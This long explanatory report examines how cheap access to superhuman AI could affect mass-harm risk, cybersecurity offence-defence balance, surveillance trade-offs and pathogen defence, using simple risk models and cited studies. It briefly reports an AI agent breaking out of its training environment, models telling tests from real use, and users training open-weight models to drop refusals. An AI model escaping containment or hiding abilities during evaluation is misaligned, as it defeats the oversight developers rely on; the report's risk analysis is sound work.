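# Widespread access to superhuman AI: effects on security, work and the balance of power

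## What the claim says and who can use what today

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence that outperforms the best people at nearly every kind of mental work, and they have already succeeded at some tasks. Much of the debate is about what such systems might do on their own, but a separate worry is about who would use them. The claim is that AI stronger than any individual human would cause instability if it became cheap enough for almost anyone to use. A handful of people with a grievance could do harm that now takes a state's laboratories and staff. Workers who sell their expertise for a living would compete with machines that supply it for a few cents. Governments would lose confidence that their forces could still deter or defeat a rival.

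Nearly every useful technology upsets something, so "instability" needs a narrower definition. Here, a technology is destabilising if it makes large, fast or violent changes in an existing balance more likely. The balance may be between attackers and defenders, workers and owners, or states.

These are three separate claims, and one could be true while the others are false. They also need different evidence, since we can't judge the risk of bioterrorism from wage statistics, or deterrence from a laboratory trial with novices. Whether more people could do mass harm depends on how many want to, what stops them at present, and whether AI removes that obstacle. The harm to workers would come from millions of employers and customers making lawful, sensible purchases, so even perfect protection against weapons-making would not reduce it. The military argument depends on what leaders believe about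 a rival's strength. It does not strictly require widespread access, because two governments with secret models could frighten each other enough, but wider access would give similar tools to more states and armed groups and make it less certain who has them.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, drew similar distinctions in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He listed as separate risks economic disruption, misuse for destruction, and misuse for seizing power, in which a dictator or a company uses AI to dominate everyone else. That last danger plausibly grows as fewer people hold the technology, so anyone who wants to restrict access to prevent destruction has to take it into account.

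### Two senses of "superhuman"

A system is superhuman in the narrow sense if it outperforms the best individual humans at a particular task. Chess programs have met this standard for decades without disrupting anything outside chess. A system is superhuman in the strong sense if it outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" comes close to the strong sense. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It could do anything a person can do through a computer, work alone on a task for days or weeks, and direct laboratory equipment. The hardware used to train it could then run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Running that many copies depends on the amount of hardware, so a person with an ordinary subscription would get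 only some hours of one copy's time.

The systems on sale in December 2026 fall between the two senses. AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, and on those problems it has outperformed almost every living mathematician. It is less reliable at more ordinary tasks. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, introduced a model called GPT-6 Astra in September. The company reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task.

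Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November with strong test results. Early testers complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops and declared tasks finished too soon, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026), though OpenAI believes some of them missed last-minute improvements. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, had described a similar pattern in February. It found that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture or recovering from simple mistakes during long tasks. The report calls this uneven ability "jagged".

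There is no agreed measure of how far an AI system's abilities exceed those of people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed in November that AI companies agree to limit this gap. They suggested measuring it by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but did not say what the first limit should be.

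The difference between the senses matters because the three parts of the claim require different levels of AI ability. Mass harm might require AI that is superhuman in only one dangerous field, or just competent enough to guide a novice through it. A military upset could also come from narrow superiority, such as in finding flaws in an enemy's software. Human work in general would lose its value only if AI came much closer to the strong sense, because people can otherwise move to tasks where machines still fail.

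### Four meanings of "access"

In its fullest form, widespread access means that almost anyone can use a superhuman system at low cost, through a company's service or on their own hardware. In practice, access comes in degrees, and people who argue about it often mean different things by it.

Access depends partly on permission. Developers decide who may use a model at all, and customers add their own rules. OpenAI leaves GPT-6.2 switched off in corporate and university workspaces until an owner enables it, according to Digital Matters' release guide, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI also forbids subscribers to share passwords or resell access, and it may restrict the accounts of those who misuse the service, according to its *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*.

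How much computing a customer can use, however, depends on money. AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes. Digital Matters reports that programmers who connect their own software to GPT-6.2 Astra pay $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At that price, $100 buys 2.5 million written tokens, and $100 million buys a million times as many. Both customers "have access to Astra", but the richer one can run thousands of copies on one project, or try a hard problem ten thousand ways and keep the attempt that succeeds.

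A model's weights are the internal numbers that it acquires in training and that determine its behaviour. When a developer releases open weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model. Nobody can then close the user's account, raise the price or withdraw the model, and a user with some skill can train it to stop refusing requests. OpenAI, by contrast, offers GPT-6.2 only as a service. The best open-weight models are some months behind the frontier models, which are the most capable at a given time.

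Two people who use the same model may meet different safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from helping with harm, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its output and monitoring accounts. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Researchers call such help uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other resources they already have, so a chatbot that only repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the book.

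These forms of access can move in opposite directions on the same day. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it charged programmers 20% less than for GPT-6 Astra but tightened the cybersecurity safeguards. The company warned that the tighter safeguards might hamper some of the legitimate searches for software flaws that help defend computer systems, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026).

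### What a billion users have

OpenAI announced more than 1 billion active users in July 2026, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported. By early December ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion users a week, and more than 100 million subscriptions, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. Roughly one user in twelve pays. (The company's February figure of 50 million left out business customers, so the apparent doubling overstates the growth.)

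OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* shows that more than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mostly in a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. But AI is still far from reaching "almost anyone". Bengio and colleagues estimate that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

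What these users get depends on what they pay. The table lists OpenAI's plans for individuals and its direct service for programmers, with US prices. Work is OpenAI's tool for delegating whole projects, and Codex is its tool for writing software.

| Plan | Price | Strongest model | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Nothing | GPT-5.6 Luna | Unlimited everyday text; caps on files, images and data analysis |
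| Go | $8 a month | GPT-5.6 Luna | Higher caps than Free |
| Plus | $20 a month | GPT-6.2 Astra, in Work and Codex | A limited allowance |
| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 a month | GPT-6.2 Astra, in Work and Codex | More use at each price; the fastest mode for Astra only at $500 |
| Direct connection | $8 per million tokens read, $40 per million written | GPT-6.2 Astra | The customer's budget |

The largest step in the table is between $8 and $20. In August, OpenAI removed the limit on everyday messages for free users, which it described as a step toward "more abundant intelligence", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers*. But free users chat with Luna, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, and OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?* says Go subscribers also get Luna when they ask for longer reasoning. Luna is one of a family of three models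 that OpenAI was already offering in July. At that time, only paying users could use the family's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026).

eesel AI's *GPT-6 Astra pricing* lists what programmers pay per million output tokens as $1.20 for Luna and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI evidently expects customers to notice a difference in ability, though not necessarily one as large as the thirty-three-fold difference in price.

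Even people on expensive plans get only limited use of the strongest models. Notebookcheck reported that in the autumn, subscribers on the $100 plan could send GPT-6 Astra 50 messages a week in the ordinary chat window, and those on the $200 plan could send 200. A standard business seat allowed 15 messages a month to the Pro version of GPT-6, which runs on Astra, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*.

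Developers also have models that no customer can buy on any of these plans, because they train and test a model before they sell it. Constantin reports that OpenAI suspended work on its most capable models in September, by its own account "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent broke out of the closed environment in which the company was training it. Access today therefore has at least three levels. A small number of employees have the strongest systems, about a hundred million subscribers have varying amounts of access to the next best, and a billion or so people have a cheap model that is still very good by the standards of two years ago. Prices are falling, and what only employees can use now may reach everybody later, but it has not yet.

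### What different kinds of evidence can establish

The claim is about cheap and general use of AI that is superhuman in the strong sense. Such use therefore does not exist anywhere, and all evidence about its effects is indirect. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

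Only arguments and formal models can deal directly with a future in which superhuman AI is widely available. An economist can work out what happens to wages if machines do every task more cheaply than people, and a reader can check each step. But the answer is only as good as the assumptions, and we can't learn from a valid derivation how many would-be mass murderers there are or how fast firms will replace staff.

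Controlled experiments measure uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the results, so they can be fairly sure that AI caused the difference. The findings may not hold for other models, participants or tasks, and a model is out of date within months. In dangerous subjects, researchers must also use harmless stand-ins. When models are tested on their own, according to Bengio and colleagues, they now more often distinguish the test from real use, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability before release.

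Records of real misuse prove that people have misused AI outside the laboratory, but they are poor at showing how often it happens. A company sees only its own accounts and catches only some offenders, and a person who runs open weights at home may leave no record with the developer. It is also hard to know what an offender would have managed without AI. And if an event might happen once in fifty years, several years without one are weak reassurance.

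Labour data cover millions of workers and what they are actually paid, which no experiment can match. But the data arrive late, and economists have to separate the effect of AI from those of interest rates, trade and everything else that influences hiring. The data also describe an economy in which AI still does many jobs badly, so a small effect today could be followed by a large one later, or a large one might never come.

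Nobody can run a trial to answer the military question, so historians compare earlier weapons and recent wars. These cases show how governments have behaved when frightened, including how often they misjudged a new weapon. But the cases are few, and none involved a technology that people could copy at almost no cost.

Expert forecasts give numerical estimates where the other methods give none, and they show how much informed people disagree. But forecasters have no track record to check on unprecedented catastrophes, and many of the published estimates predate the AI models now on sale.

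## The misuse argument: ability, motive and the number of people

The fear that technology could let one person kill on a huge scale is older than today's AI. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a *Wired* magazine essay by the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, compared the weapons of the twentieth century with what genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might allow in the twenty-first. Joy wrote that nuclear weapons had needed rare raw materials and protected information, and that chemical and biological programmes had tended to need large-scale facilities. He argued that the newer technologies would need only knowledge, and called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Some of their products could also copy themselves, so an engineered organism, unlike a bomb, could keep spreading after its release.

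A passing remark in Joy's essay comes closest to the argument people make today. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", had the motive to kill but lacked the skills to do it on a large scale. He killed three people with bombs over 17 years, and Joy thought it lucky that he was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

### Easy nukes

A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that this was luck, and imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, tries to contain the discovery. He can't persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the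 US government bans nuclear physics, the researchers it dismisses will guess the reason, and scientists abroad will find the method anyway. Confiscating the world's glass and batteries would be just as hard. Extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious go on to destroy many cities.

His hypothesis is that some level of technology would make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

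- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance, and so no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. A few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

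Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. A "Type-1 vulnerability" exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, under the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.

In this definition, greater destructiveness can make up for less ease of use, and vice versa. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a biological agent able to kill billions from one release, Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably end within a few years, because only one team would need to succeed. He leaves open whether any such technology can be discovered, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none can.

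### Ability and motive

Bostrom's thought experiment depends on a new and terrible invention. Amodei argues that AI could have a similar effect with weapons that specialists can already make, by giving other people the skill to make them.

Mass killing takes both ability and motive, and he thinks few people have both. Ability and motive may even be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined character and a lot to lose. There are exceptions, such as Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who appears to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its earlier attempts at biological weapons had failed, even though they involved a member who had trained in virology at Kyoto University.

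Amodei fears that with "a genius in everyone's pocket", a disturbed loner who wants to kill but lacks the skill would gain the ability of a virologist who would never want to. He worries less about any single dangerous fact than about weeks or months of patient troubleshooting, like the help technical support gives someone whose computer won't start.

Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to contradict him. He replies that this is a selection effect. When attacks are hard, only able people succeed, so they will be over-represented among known attackers even if they are less inclined to violence than everyone else. He says that many of those who commit crimes needing little ability, such as school shootings, are less able.

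### A simple model

Let N be the number of people who have access to the means of mass harm, m the share of them who try to use it in a given year, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks per year is then

L = N × m × s

If attacks occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of getting through T years without one is exp(−LT), so the chance of at least one is

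1 − exp(−LT)

The numbers in this table are illustrative, and none of them is an estimate.

| Case | N | m | s | L | Chance of an attack in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled people only | 30,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.5 | 0.0015 | 1.5% |
| A billion users | 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 1 | Over 99.9% |
| A billion users, half as many willing | 1 billion | 1 in 20 million | 0.01 | 0.5 | 99.3% |
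| A billion users, 95 times fewer willing | 1 billion | 1 in 950 million | 0.01 | 0.0105 | 10% |

The novices in the second row are fifty times less likely to succeed than the experts in the first, and no more inclined to try. But there are more than 30,000 times as many novices, so the risk still rises from small to near certainty.

Halving m would halve the risk from the experts, to about 0.75%. Among the billion users, it would barely change the chance of an attack, because the model's expected number of attacks in a decade would only fall from ten to five. Getting that chance below 10% would require cutting the expected number, L, from 10 to about 0.105, a factor of about 95. Any combination of fewer people with access, fewer attempts and fewer successes that reduced L by that much would achieve this.

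N should count only the people whom AI would help. A billion people already use chatbots, but the second row assumes that a cheap model gives a novice one success in a hundred tries, and only controlled trials can measure how far today's models are from that. However, the example makes widespread access look less risky than Amodei does, because it gives experts and everybody else the same m. If ability and motive are negatively correlated, m should rise as access spreads.

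### Which actors matter most

Two published models reach different conclusions about who poses the danger. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used almost the same arithmetic to ask why we see no sign of alien civilisations. In his model, E is the number of individuals, groups or states that control a means of ending civilisation, and P is the yearly chance that each of them triggers it, on purpose or by accident. The median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years, where 0.7 is the rounded natural logarithm of 2. His formula has no s, because E counts only those who can both make and deliver the weapon. For nuclear weapons he put E at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia.

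For biotechnology, Sotos searched a database of medical research for articles on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. He found more than 1.5 million author names, about 180,000 of them on five or more articles. He thought a few innovations could raise E to 10,000. If P were 1 in 10 million, median survival would then be about 700 years, but the risk would reach 1% within ten years. If E were 180,000, to include all the regular authors, the same P would give a median of about 39 years.

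Writing five articles on genetic techniques does not show that someone could end civilisation, and Sotos concedes that far fewer people engineer artificial organisms. He chose his values of P to see what would follow from them. The model does show that a tiny P is little reassurance when E is large, because a million people with a P of 1 in a billion are exactly as dangerous as 10,000 with a P of 1 in 10 million.

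Sotos treats all actors as equally capable, whereas Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, let capability vary. In their model, an attacker must complete a chain of steps to get from intention to the release of a biological agent. The chance of completing each step rises with the attacker's power along an S-shaped curve. Power follows a power law, so a few actors are very strong and a great many are weak. They found that if an attack occurred, it would probably come from one of the few powerful actors, even though weak actors are far more numerous.

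An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose one state laboratory passes each step nine times out of ten, and 10,000 amateurs, each as willing to try as the laboratory, pass each step three times out of ten. If there are ten steps, the laboratory accounts for about six times as many expected releases as the amateurs combined. If there are only five, the amateurs account for about forty times as many as the laboratory. Sandberg and Nelson report the same reversal in their model, in which weaker actors can quickly overtake stronger ones as the number of steps falls. AI could cause this reversal without removing any steps. If it raised the amateurs' chance at each of the ten steps from 0.3 to 0.5, they would account for about 28 times as many expected releases as the laboratory.

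So the present danger may come mostly from people who already have skill or backing. The terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin argued in the West Point journal CTC Sentinel (2022) that the most significant new biological risks came largely from scientists with questionable motives, groups acting for hostile states, and irresponsible experimenters. States have used biological weapons before. Japan, for example, caused a plague epidemic in China during the Second World War, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*.

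Sandberg and Nelson also found that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one does most to limit the attacker. AI that made nine steps trivial would give an amateur little help if the tenth remained out of reach. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that such a step exists. In his view, nobody can calculate how a new organism will spread in the real world, and finding out takes resources that only large programmes have, whatever AI they use. He concludes that poorly resourced actors cannot cause a global biological catastrophe. Even if he is right, his argument does not rule out much smaller attacks that would still be terrible.

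### Doubtful assumptions

The simple model treats attacks as independent, but violent people copy one another. Amodei points out that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings became more common later, with no change in technology to explain the shift. Copying would cluster attacks, with longer quiet periods and more attacks in the bad periods.

Attackers who rely on AI would also use the same few models, so a fatal mistake in the models' advice would make all their attacks fail. Suppose s is equally likely to be 0.02 or zero. On average s is still 0.01 and L is still 1, but the ten-year chance of an attack falls from near certainty to about 50%. The table's figure of over 99.9% therefore comes partly from treating s and m as known, when they are not.

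The inputs need not stay constant either. When Sotos let the number of capable actors grow by 1% a year, median survival fell from 600 years to about 190. Bostrom expects that a first attack would put the idea in everyone's mind, which would probably raise m.

The model leaves out that defenders learn too. It assumes that 100 of the billion users try every year and 99 of them fail. Police, doctors or the AI company would notice some of these failures, and it is hard to believe that governments would see several hundred and change nothing. Sotos doubts that this would be enough. A defence against one kind of attack may not stop others, and it helps only after someone has manufactured and distributed it, perhaps in billions of doses. AI may speed up that work as well, so the model would also need an assumption about whether attackers or defenders gain more.

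### Is there any sign of it?

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to a draft of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) noted that many people in technology believed small groups were becoming able to do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes and hacking. He had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly's 2012 claim that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, who later co-authored the risk chain model and who had looked for a strong trend in damage by small actors without finding one.

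Hanson also feared that policy built on very unlikely disasters would go wrong, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. It may be very hard to weigh an extreme scenario that favours more government against an equally extreme one that favours less.

People have also predicted this danger too early. In 2003 one writer said that the home molecular laboratory was "not far off", and in 2008 another imagined people of average intelligence creating new organisms in their garages. In 2014, *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* listed the threat from home biology among the field's "myths".

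Hanson's objection is a good one against the view that the danger has been rising steadily. Joy claimed 26 years ago that mass destruction was within reach of individuals, and his timing looks wrong. The objection is weaker against the argument about AI, which implies a flat record while few people have the ability and a sharp change once many do. The record is also short. Twenty-five years without a catastrophic attack would rule out, at the 95% confidence level, only rates higher than about one every eight years.

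### Do enough people want to?

Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that hardly anyone may want to carry out a biological attack, even if AI makes one feasible for millions of people. The attacker could easily catch the disease and would find it hard to choose the victims. Many violent people have military-style fantasies, which such an attack would do little to satisfy. It would also take months, and most disturbed people don't have the patience.

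*Going Viral* reports that only 38 of the more than 200,000 terrorist events in the Global Terrorism Database between 1970 and 2019 involved biological weapons. That is less than one a year, or very roughly one a year for every eight billion people. If we use this rate for m in the simple model, and keep a billion users and a success rate of 1 in 100, the chance of an attack in ten years is a little over 1%. The value of m in the table is about 800 times higher, and that difference accounts for nearly all of the alarming result.

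But the low rate has two possible explanations. Perhaps few people want to use biological weapons, in which case better access to expertise would change little. Or perhaps more people would like to, but don't try because they know they would fail. We can't tell which from the 38 events, since they come from decades when almost nobody had the skill.

Amodei accepts that motive and ability might by chance never coincide, but he calls this "very flimsy protection". The motives of disturbed people can change for any reason or none. Ideological terrorists are often patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. Advances in biology might one day allow attacks on people of a particular ancestry, which would add a motive that hardly exists now. He thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as the means become widely available, but he sees a serious risk of a major one across millions of people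 and a few years.

These replies show that m could rise, but not how far. His remark that the motive "only has to materialize once" to cause the harm is true, but it would be equally true if the expected wait were a thousand years. Better evidence may come from the AI companies, because people who want this kind of help can now ask an AI for it.

### Preventive policing and its price

If m is high enough to matter, persuasion won't lower it enough. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10%. He reasons that the number of willing people needed to cause devastation with a technology nobody has invented yet is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, so halving the residual would make the difference only if the true number fell in a narrow range. Punishment doesn't help much either, since members of the residual are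 willing to act even if they suffer for it.

Bostrom suggests targeted measures for some cases, such as background checks in certain laboratories, or having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody needs to own a synthesis machine. His general remedy is preventive policing good enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. To show how far this could go, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

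The system would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might come with only days or hours of warning. He therefore considers building it in advance and keeping it on standby.

Bostrom largely concedes the obvious objection that this invites totalitarianism. He writes that such powers could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life, and that even a system on standby may make oppression more likely. He does not say whether the protection would be worth it. Amodei similarly fears that an overreaction to AI-driven terrorism could lead to "an autocratic surveillance state".

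Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that surveillance might defeat its own purpose. He argues that membership of the apocalyptic residual can change, and that totalitarian rule is one of the things that drives people into it. Creeping surveillance could then radicalise more people, which would seem to justify more surveillance.

In the simple model with a billion users, surveillance would have to stop about 99% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed to bring the ten-year chance of a successful attack near 10%. If it stopped 90%, the chance would still be 63% if it left m unchanged, and 95% if it tripled m.

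Ćirković would rather reduce the residual by opposing totalitarian movements and deradicalising people, and map possible technologies in advance so that researchers can avoid the worst. His evidence for the vicious circle is weak. He names the effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, whom the Cultural Revolution turns against humanity, and he has no figures for how many real people have turned against humanity in this way. But the case against the Panopticon holds even if he is wrong about this, because people would have to live under it even if nobody ever attempted an attack.

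## Who gains when attackers and defenders have the same AI

If almost anyone can use a superhuman AI, so can the police, software companies and vaccine laboratories. Equal access doesn't necessarily leave both sides where they started, because attackers and defenders have different jobs. An attacker can pick one target and one weak point, while a defender has to protect all of them, often by persuading other people to install an update or take a vaccine. AI supplies skilled mental work, so it most helps the side that was short of it. It helps less when, for example, a bank already knows about a flaw but hasn't got round to fixing it.

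Scholars of war call the relative ease of attack and defence the offence-defence balance. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), the political scientists Glaser and Kaufmann define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. They were answering critics who said nobody could measure it.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that states are worst off when attackers have a moderate advantage. Many theorists hold that easy attack makes states worse off, because each fears the other, arms itself and may strike first. In the paper's model of two states, keeping the peace takes little military spending when defence is much easier than attack. When attack is much easier, war is likely but tends to be quick and small. In between, states pay for large armies and still sometimes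 fight large wars. The result about short wars does not apply to epidemics, which don't stop when one side wins.

### When both sides grow

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) asks whether the balance between attack and defence stays the same when both sides spend more, or when technology makes their spending go further. Describing the balance as a fixed ratio assumes that it does. For example, if $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defence, a fixed ratio implies that $6 million will just overcome $2 million. AI could make both sides' spending go much further by multiplying the software flaws each can find or the drones each can fly.

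If a country builds a wall along only half its border, invaders can go round it. Twice the budget would let the country close the gap, and the second half of the wall would be worth far more than the first. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited this in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have defended itself notably better if both countries had had double the resources.

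They call this pattern "offensive-then-defensive scaling". Growth on both sides first helps the attacker, who can exploit more gaps, and later helps the defender, who eventually closes them all. Four conditions are together enough to produce it:

- A defender who fully protects one point can stop almost any attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully protect every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can probably exploit at least one gap.
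- A single gap lets the attacker do significant harm, and without one the attacker achieves almost nothing.

Missile defence will probably never give full protection. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. On average, two out of ten missiles get through, and if both sides have ten times as many, 20 do. To prevent this, the ship would have to fill the air with interceptors, which would get in each other's way. Defensive drones might do better, because they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe call this far from certain.

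### A program with 100 flaws

Software fits the four conditions better. A flaw is harmless once everyone has fixed it, and a given program has only so many of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled the search for "zero-days", which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. The attacker finds 100p of them on average, and the defender has missed a share 1 − p of those. The number that only the attacker knows is then

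Z = 100p(1 − p)

In the table, the middle column assumes that every user installs every fix. The last column assumes that 30% of fixes go uninstalled.

| Chance of finding each flaw (p) | Usable flaws, all fixes installed | Usable flaws, 30% of fixes uninstalled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| 0.5 | 25.0 | 32.5 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 33.3 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 30.4 |

If everyone installs the fixes, better AI on both sides makes security worse until each side finds half the flaws, and then improves it. Security is worst midway through the transition, when each side finds many flaws but also misses many, so attackers find some that defenders haven't.

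The end of the transition is also less safe than an average of one remaining flaw suggests. At p = 0.99 the attacker has a 63% chance of holding at least one flaw, and p must reach about 0.999 before that chance falls below 10%. One flaw may be enough to cause damage, but an October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that an attack commonly takes several actions and that the defender has a chance to detect each one.

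The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, which is less likely to hold if they have the same AI than if they have different but equally good ones. Two copies of the same AI will probably find many of the same flaws, and the defender can fix any flaw that both sides find. If p is 0.5 but the defender finds 80% of the flaws the attacker finds, the attacker has 10 usable flaws instead of 25. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that automated tools might have this effect, and that it could offset the attackers' early advantage.

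It also matters who improves first. If the defender reaches p = 0.9 while the attacker is still at 0.5, the attacker has five usable flaws, compared with 45 if the positions are reversed. This is the reason for giving defenders new models first.

Real programs also change, and AI coding assistants can introduce new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to win in the long run only if defenders can find a large majority of the flaws in their systems and find them faster than new ones appear.

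### The fixes nobody installs

The last column of the table is much worse for the defender than the middle one. At p = 0.99 the defender has found almost everything, yet attackers can still use about 30 flaws, nearly all of which have a published fix. The number of usable flaws peaks at about 36, when p is roughly 0.7, and falls only slightly after that. If half or more of the fixes went uninstalled, the number would never fall, and each advance in AI would help attackers even if both sides got it on the same day.

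These assumptions are plausible. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a UK government finding that only 32% of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came two months after Microsoft had released the fix, yet it hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses.

The credit-reporting company Equifax did try to act on a warning that year. Its staff installed an urgent update within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in two months later and stole records on about 148 million Americans, and Equifax took 76 days to notice. An audit had recommended automated patching years earlier.

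Murphy and Stone call such firms "trailing-edge organizations" and argue that many have escaped attack only because skilled criminals are scarce and have better targets. AI would make it worthwhile to attack them too. It would also help attackers turn the public description of a flaw into a working attack more quickly, so slow firms would have less time to install a fix after it is published. A company that doesn't invest in defence would gain little from Garfinkel and Dafoe's later, defensive phase.

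Repair can also become the bottleneck inside a well-run company. A team that hears of 40 flaws a month and can fix 50 has no backlog. If AI raises reports to 200 a month and fixes to 100, the backlog grows by 100 a month, although the team works twice as fast. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models this problem and adds that an overloaded team gets worse at choosing which flaws to fix first. It concludes that faster discovery is not enough without faster repair, less exposed software and fewer connections through which an intruder can spread.

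Finding flaws can also be the slow step. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), attacks stay under control only if they grow more slowly than defenders can find flaws and more slowly than they can patch them. In the paper's numerical example, AI speeds up both attack and defence. Patching becomes fast enough, but discovery can't keep up, and the number of attacks grows without limit. Speeding up both sides equally can therefore upset a stable balance, because the slower defensive step may no longer keep pace with attacks. At present that step is more often repair, since AI has made flaws easier to find and many organisations still update their systems by hand.

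AI can both find and fix flaws in software. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 61%, according to the October 2025 update. But someone still has to install a patch written by AI, and a hospital may be reluctant to restart equipment that patients are using.

### Why pathogens are harder to stop

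Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogen attacks to future work, and it is hard to see how a defender could protect every point against them. A software company can copy a fix to a billion computers for almost nothing, but a vaccine needs the mass manufacture and delivery that made Sotos doubtful. People must also be willing to take it.

Amodei is pessimistic because a pathogen spreads by itself, while people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment across large populations very quickly. Malicious software can also spread by itself, as WannaCry did, but a fix already existed in that case. There would probably be no vaccine ready for a newly engineered virus.

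If cases double every five days and nothing slows them, a delay of 100 days turns one case into about a million. A hundred days is also the target in the 100 Days Mission, the vaccine coalition CEPI's plan for future pandemics. AI might shorten vaccine design, but *Bioweapons*, an online research report, notes that scientists designed the first COVID-19 vaccines within days. Testing, manufacturing and delivering them took many months, and a more capable chatbot would not by itself increase manufacturing capacity.

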